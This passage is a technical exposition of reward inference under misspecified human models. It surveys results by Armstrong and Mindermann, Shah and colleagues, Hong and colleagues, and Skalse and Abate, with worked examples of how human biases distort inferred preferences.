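The default also works reasonably well when one option is clearly better. In the yellow-light study, participants chose the better option in 93% of the trials where the expected rewards were far apart. Systematic errors mattered when the options were close, as with the two towers that differed by one point. The person then loses little by choosing the worse option, and a robot that misreads her choice may get her reward function only slightly wrong.

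But a person's small mistake can have serious consequences when a robot doesn't expect it. In another of Kwon and colleagues' examples, an autonomous car waits to turn left while a human driver approaches a yellow light. If the car predicts that she will probably stop because stopping is the better choice, but she tends to take the risk, the car turns into her path.

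## Whether the error can be learned away or bounded

A designer who can't list a person's errors in advance can either have the machine learn the human model from behaviour, along with the reward function, or keep a model that is somewhat wrong and prove that the inferred reward function must be close to the true one. Theorists have found serious obstacles to both approaches, as well as conditions under which each can work.

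### One behaviour, many explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies the first approach in its most general form. In the paper, a "planner" is whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including her skills, biases and false beliefs. The Boltzmann rule with a particular β is one planner, and short-sighted planning is another. The machine observes only the behaviour and has to infer both the planner and the reward function from it.

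Suppose the woman in muddy boots has two possible actions at the front door, and she steps aside every time. At least four pairs explain this perfectly:

| Planner | Reward for stepping aside | Reward for going straight | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better action | 1 | 0 | Keep the way round clear |
| Picks the worse action | −1 | 0 | Close the way round |
| Steps aside whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Nothing makes a difference |
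| Picks the better action, but wrongly believes the way ahead is blocked | 0 | 1 | Tell her it is clear |

Watching her in more halls doesn't show which planner and reward function are hers. A planner that picks the highest reward can explain anything she does, if the reward function gives 1 to her actual choices and 0 to everything else. A planner that picks the lowest reward explains her choices equally well if the sign of that reward function is flipped, and a planner that makes the same choices regardless of reward is compatible with every reward function. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is one more action that each pair can explain.

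Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and others to show that, whatever the machine does, some compatible reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. If a robot has to either keep the way round clear or close it, and can't tell the first row of the table from the second, its best guarantee comes from tossing a coin.

The Boltzmann model has the same problem if β can be negative. If β = 1 and the reward for stepping aside is higher by 1, the model predicts that she steps aside 73% of the time. It predicts the same if β = −1 and the reward for going straight is higher by 1. Researchers avoid this by requiring β to be positive, but her choices alone can't confirm that it is. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, and argue that any method for inferring preferences needs some.

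### Why simplicity doesn't select the right pair

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. Their argument has two steps:

1. A program can compute the behaviour from any compatible pair by running the planner on the reward function. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
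2. A little extra code turns a description of the behaviour into any of the first three pairs in the table. Those pairs are therefore close to the minimum.

All three are bad explanations of a real person. On the first, for example, every slip, habit and misunderstanding is exactly what she wanted.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any pair people would find reasonable is more complex than these. It would have to record how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, so a reasonable pair includes judgements that are not in the behaviour. This part of the argument is plausible, but they present it as a conjecture.

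Their other result doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the reward in the correct pair adds at most a few lines of code, so an explanation with exactly the opposite reward function is about as simple. Small differences in length still matter, because a prior based on program length halves the probability for every extra bit, and a difference of ten bits gives odds of about 1,000 to one. But the theorem doesn't establish which program is shorter, because that depends on the programming language, so a simplicity prior might favour the correct reward function over its opposite, but only by luck.

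Information about how a person decides could help when behaviour alone can't show which reward function they have. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls. She may want his money and think she will win because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think he will win because he seems confident. The two reward functions are exact opposites. If we could read Alice's decision procedure and see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour, we could tell which one she had, provided we knew what each part of the procedure represented.

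People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. Their theorem therefore rules out learning a human model from behaviour alone, but it doesn't settle how much a machine has to assume.

### Learning a person's biases from data

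Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two modest sets of assumptions. Their motivating example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A machine that wrongly attributed this to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the paper so the student could write it again.

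Shah and colleagues first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough, because someone who always picks the worst action also plans consistently. They therefore also assumed either that the machine knows the person's reward function in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal. Ghosal and colleagues' calibration phase also relies on known rewards, but it fits only β, whereas Shah and colleagues tried to learn the whole planner.

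The planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. If the machine knows the rewards for some tasks, it holds them fixed and adjusts the network until it reproduces the person's behaviour on those tasks. It then holds the network fixed and adjusts the rewards for the remaining tasks to fit the person's behaviour there. If it knows no rewards, it first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

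The test used random 14-by-14 grids and 12 simulated people. Six were planners without noise: one optimal, two hyperbolic discounters, one short-sighted, and two who were too confident or not confident enough about where their moves would lead. The other six were the same planners with Boltzmann noise. The machine received a person's policies in 8,000 grids, and the method with known rewards used 7,000 of them to learn the planner. For comparison, the researchers trained the same network to imitate either an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational person, and tried an exact planning algorithm built for an optimal person.

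The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent earned by planning with the inferred rewards, averaged over each group of six and over all 12:

| Robot's human model | People without noise | People with Boltzmann noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
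| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner, assumes optimal | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the planner beat assuming a Boltzmann human by about 10 percentage points with known rewards and 7 without. But Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network is much larger than this benefit. That is true for people without noise, where the exact planner earned 96%, but not for noisy people. On average, the exact planner did worse than the network that assumed a Boltzmann human. The results don't include an exact planner built for a noisy person, so they lack the comparison that matters most for assistance games.

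Without the near-optimal start, joint training earned only 3% of the maximum reward. Yet for the optimal demonstrator, this version predicted actions in new grids better than any other method, with 72% accuracy. The exact planner predicted only 26% of the actions correctly, although its inferred rewards earned 98% of the maximum. Several actions are often equally good in these grids, which lowers the accuracy scores. Even so, the better predictor was worse at inferring rewards, as in Milli and Dragan's example and as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect.

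The test used only simulated people, and every task was a variation on one grid. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different tasks, because they use rules of thumb that suit each one. A robot that learned how someone plans their walks might therefore learn little about how they plan their spending.

### A small error that reverses the inference

A learned model will also contain errors. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a mostly accurate human model is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward function. Misspecification may be manageable if so, but it may be insurmountable in practice if a slight error can ruin the inference.

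Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one theorem on each side of this question. Their robot picks the reward parameters that make the data most probable under its human model. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true choice probabilities and the model's, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

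The unfavourable theorem applies whenever actions are continuous. For any dataset, assumed model and tolerance, however small, some possible human behaviour stays within that tolerance of the model but leaves the robot with a squared error of more than half the maximum.

In a simplified version of their example, the woman can turn a heating dial to any number from 0 to 1. The reward is the number on the dial if she likes warmth, and one minus that number if she likes the cold. The robot assumes β = 1, so seeing her turn the dial to 1 favours warmth by 2.7 to one.

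In fact she likes the cold. Once in a thousand times, people who like the cold choose a setting within a trillionth of the top of the dial, and otherwise they follow the Boltzmann rule. A setting that close to the top therefore favours the hypothesis that she likes the cold by more than 600 million to one. The robot draws the opposite conclusion, even though its model differs from her real behaviour by a divergence of only about 0.02.

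The proof starts with a fixed dataset and constructs a hypothetical person who departs from the robot's model at exactly those data points. Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial and think it unlikely in practice. The data are also untypical of this person, who would choose as the robot's model predicts 999 times out of 1,000. The theorem shows that a small divergence alone guarantees nothing, but it gives no reason to expect that real people's departures from the model will coincide with the data like this.

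### When the damage is bounded

The favourable theorem adds a condition called strong log-concavity. As the candidate reward parameters vary, the logarithm of each action's probability must form a single hill that curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. Hong and colleagues then prove that, on average,

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

where θ̃ is the robot's estimate, θ* is the truth, and D is the divergence at the true reward, averaged over the situations the person meets.

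The published proof has a gap, because one step treats the data as if they came from a person with reward θ̃. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound. Let L(θ) be the average of −log P(action | θ) under the robot's model. Since θ̃ minimises L, the curvature condition gives

L(θ*) − L(θ̃) ≥ (c/2) × ‖θ̃ − θ*‖²

The left side measures how much worse the model fits her behaviour at θ* than at θ̃. It can't exceed D, the gap between the fit at θ* and a perfect fit. In this argument, only the robot's model has to satisfy the condition.

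Suppose the woman has only two options, and the way round the rug is worth 2 more to her than the straight route. A robot that assumes β = 1 expects her to go round 88% of the time, but she is a little careless and does so 80% of the time. D is then 0.027. The robot infers that the gap in value between the routes is 1.39, which is off by 0.61. If it knows in advance that the gap lies between −2 and 2, then c is about 0.105 and the bound allows an error of at most 0.71.

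If the robot knows only that the gap lies between −5 and 5, c falls to 0.007 and the bound allows an error of 2.8, which is enough for the robot to infer that she prefers the straight route. When a person is almost certain to choose one option, a change in the gap barely affects her behaviour, so a tiny error in the model can correspond to a large difference in reward. The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so a designer has to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the error the bound allows.

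The condition can fail without any contrived quirk. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move only if an unknown reward is below 4 or above 6. The probability of going up therefore has two peaks as a function of that reward, and the robot can settle on the wrong one.

They also bound D for two particular biases, false beliefs about how the world responds and a wrong discount factor. The bound for false beliefs is

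D ≤ 2 × |A| × R_max × Δ / (1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and Δ is the largest error in the person's beliefs about what follows an action. The paper's grid worlds have five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, so D can be up to 75,000 times Δ. An error of 1% in her beliefs gives a bound of 750, which is far too large to reassure anyone.

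### Tests with simulated and real behaviour

The experimental results are more encouraging than these constants. In three grid worlds, a simulated person could collect a nearby reward of 1 or take a more dangerous route to a goal worth 3. Some underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, and others undervalued later rewards. As Hong and colleagues increased either bias, the error in the inferred value of the goal grew at most in proportion to the divergence. They found the same pattern in the game *Lunar Lander*, where the robot inferred the landing pad's position from players who had false beliefs about the physics or too little practice.

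They then recorded 10 people playing the game and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The robot's model of a player mixed a near-optimal policy with this imitation. As the imitation's share increased, both the divergence and the error in the reward fell.

This is encouraging, but the test was easy in two respects. Every step moved the robot's model directly towards the policy that had generated the data, so the error was bound to be small by the end, and the results show only that nothing went badly wrong along the way. They don't show what happens when a designer improves a model in one respect and leaves another bias untouched, which is how human models usually improve. The robot also had only one number to infer.

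### Which departures each model tolerates

Hong and colleagues ask how large an error is. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate ask instead which kinds of error are harmless. Suppose the robot assumes human model f, the person actually follows model g, and the robot has unlimited data. In their definition, f is robust to g if four conditions hold:

- Whenever f with one reward function produces the same behaviour as g with another, the two reward functions are equivalent.
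- The robot would also learn an equivalent reward function if f were correct.
- The person never behaves in a way that f rules out.
- The two models are different.

"Equivalent" has two meanings here. Under the weaker one, the reward functions have the same optimal policies. Under the stronger one, they rank all policies in the same order.

| Robot's model | Errors tolerated if only the best policies must match | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking must match |
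|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | None | None |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if every action is possible and the best are the most frequent | A wrong β |

The Boltzmann model does well in the middle column. It tolerates normal noise in place of Gumbel noise, a β that varies between states, and an ε-greedy person who picks at random one time in ten. It even tolerates a systematic error, such as consistently choosing the same second-best action too rarely, as long as the best action is still chosen most often.

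The class excludes people whose bias makes them choose something other than the best action most often, such as the woman who forgets her boots on most days and the short-sighted walker who heads for the smaller reward. It also excludes the commuter who drives half the time and splits the rest equally between a red bus and a blue bus. All three options are equally good, but the robot concludes that she prefers the car because she drives most often.

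The last column is much stricter. Suppose the ε-greedy woman goes round the rug on 93.3% of days and takes each of the other two routes on 3.3%. A robot that assumes a Boltzmann human correctly learns that the way round is best, but it concludes that cutting the corner is no better than walking straight across, although she prefers the corner by 1. If someone blocks the way round, the robot can't tell which of the other two routes to choose for her. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a similar limit for observers of no-regret learners.

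The perfect-choice model fails because a single slip by the human can produce a wrong inference, as in the hall example. It can go wrong even without a slip, because if the human always takes the same one of two equally good routes, the model implies that the other is worse.

Maximum causal entropy comes in between because it models a human who also values having several options. Suppose that stepping straight ahead leads to three routes worth 1 each, and stepping aside leads to one route worth 0.5. A woman who follows the ordinary Boltzmann rule steps ahead 62% of the time. A robot that assumes maximum causal entropy takes her to value having three routes at an extra log 3 ≈ 1.1. It therefore infers that each route ahead is worth 0.6 less to her than the route to the side, when each is actually worth 0.5 more.

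None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor, or to wrong beliefs about what each action leads to, even under the weaker meaning of "equivalent". Skalse and Abate find the sensitivity to the discount factor surprising, because researchers often choose its value somewhat arbitrarily. If reward functions can take any form, the guarantees also don't carry over to an environment where actions have different effects, even when the human model is correct.

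### How the favourable and unfavourable results fit together

On false beliefs and discount factors, Hong and colleagues bound the damage from a small mistake, while Skalse and Abate find that no mistake is acceptable. These results may be compatible, because Skalse and Abate's test is pass-fail and requires the best policies to match exactly for every possible reward function. A discount factor of 0.97 in place of 0.98 fails the test just as 0.1 would. Skalse and Abate expected a slightly wrong discount factor to give similar policies, but left the question for later work.

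*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaced this test with a distance between reward functions. The distance calculation first removes differences that can't affect how policies rank, then rescales what is left to a standard length. Reward functions that rank all policies the same way are at distance 0, and exact opposites are at distance 1. Skalse and Abate conclude that even by this graded measure, very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

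They also criticise Hong and colleagues' use of squared distance to compare reward functions. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 changes no decision, but the result is far from the original by that measure. Two reward functions with tiny values and opposite signs are close together, even though they lead to opposite policies.

The same mistake can be small on one measure and large on the other. Suppose the woman prefers the way round to the straight route by 0.02, and these are again her only two options. With β = 1, the robot expects her to take the way round 50.5% of the time. Because of a small habit, she takes it only 49.5% of the time, so the robot infers that she prefers the straight route by 0.02. The divergence is 0.0002 and the squared error is 0.0016, well within Hong and colleagues' bound. On Skalse and Abate's scale, the distance is 1, the largest possible.

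Whether this mistake matters depends on what the robot does next. If it chooses a route for her in the same hall, she loses 0.02. If the preference comes from a weight on each step across the rug, and the next rug is 100 steps long, she loses 2. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't bound the lost reward without knowing where the robot will act, because some environments amplify small disagreements.

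Skalse and Abate's distance ignores the size of the reward, so it doesn't distinguish someone who barely cares from someone who cares a great deal. That is the right caution for a robot that will pursue the inferred reward function on its own in untested environments. In an assistance game, however, the robot often weighs the person's reward against something measured in known units, such as the electricity a detour uses or the bother of being asked. The size of the gap then matters, because a robot that knew it was only 0.02 would see little to gain by acting on it.
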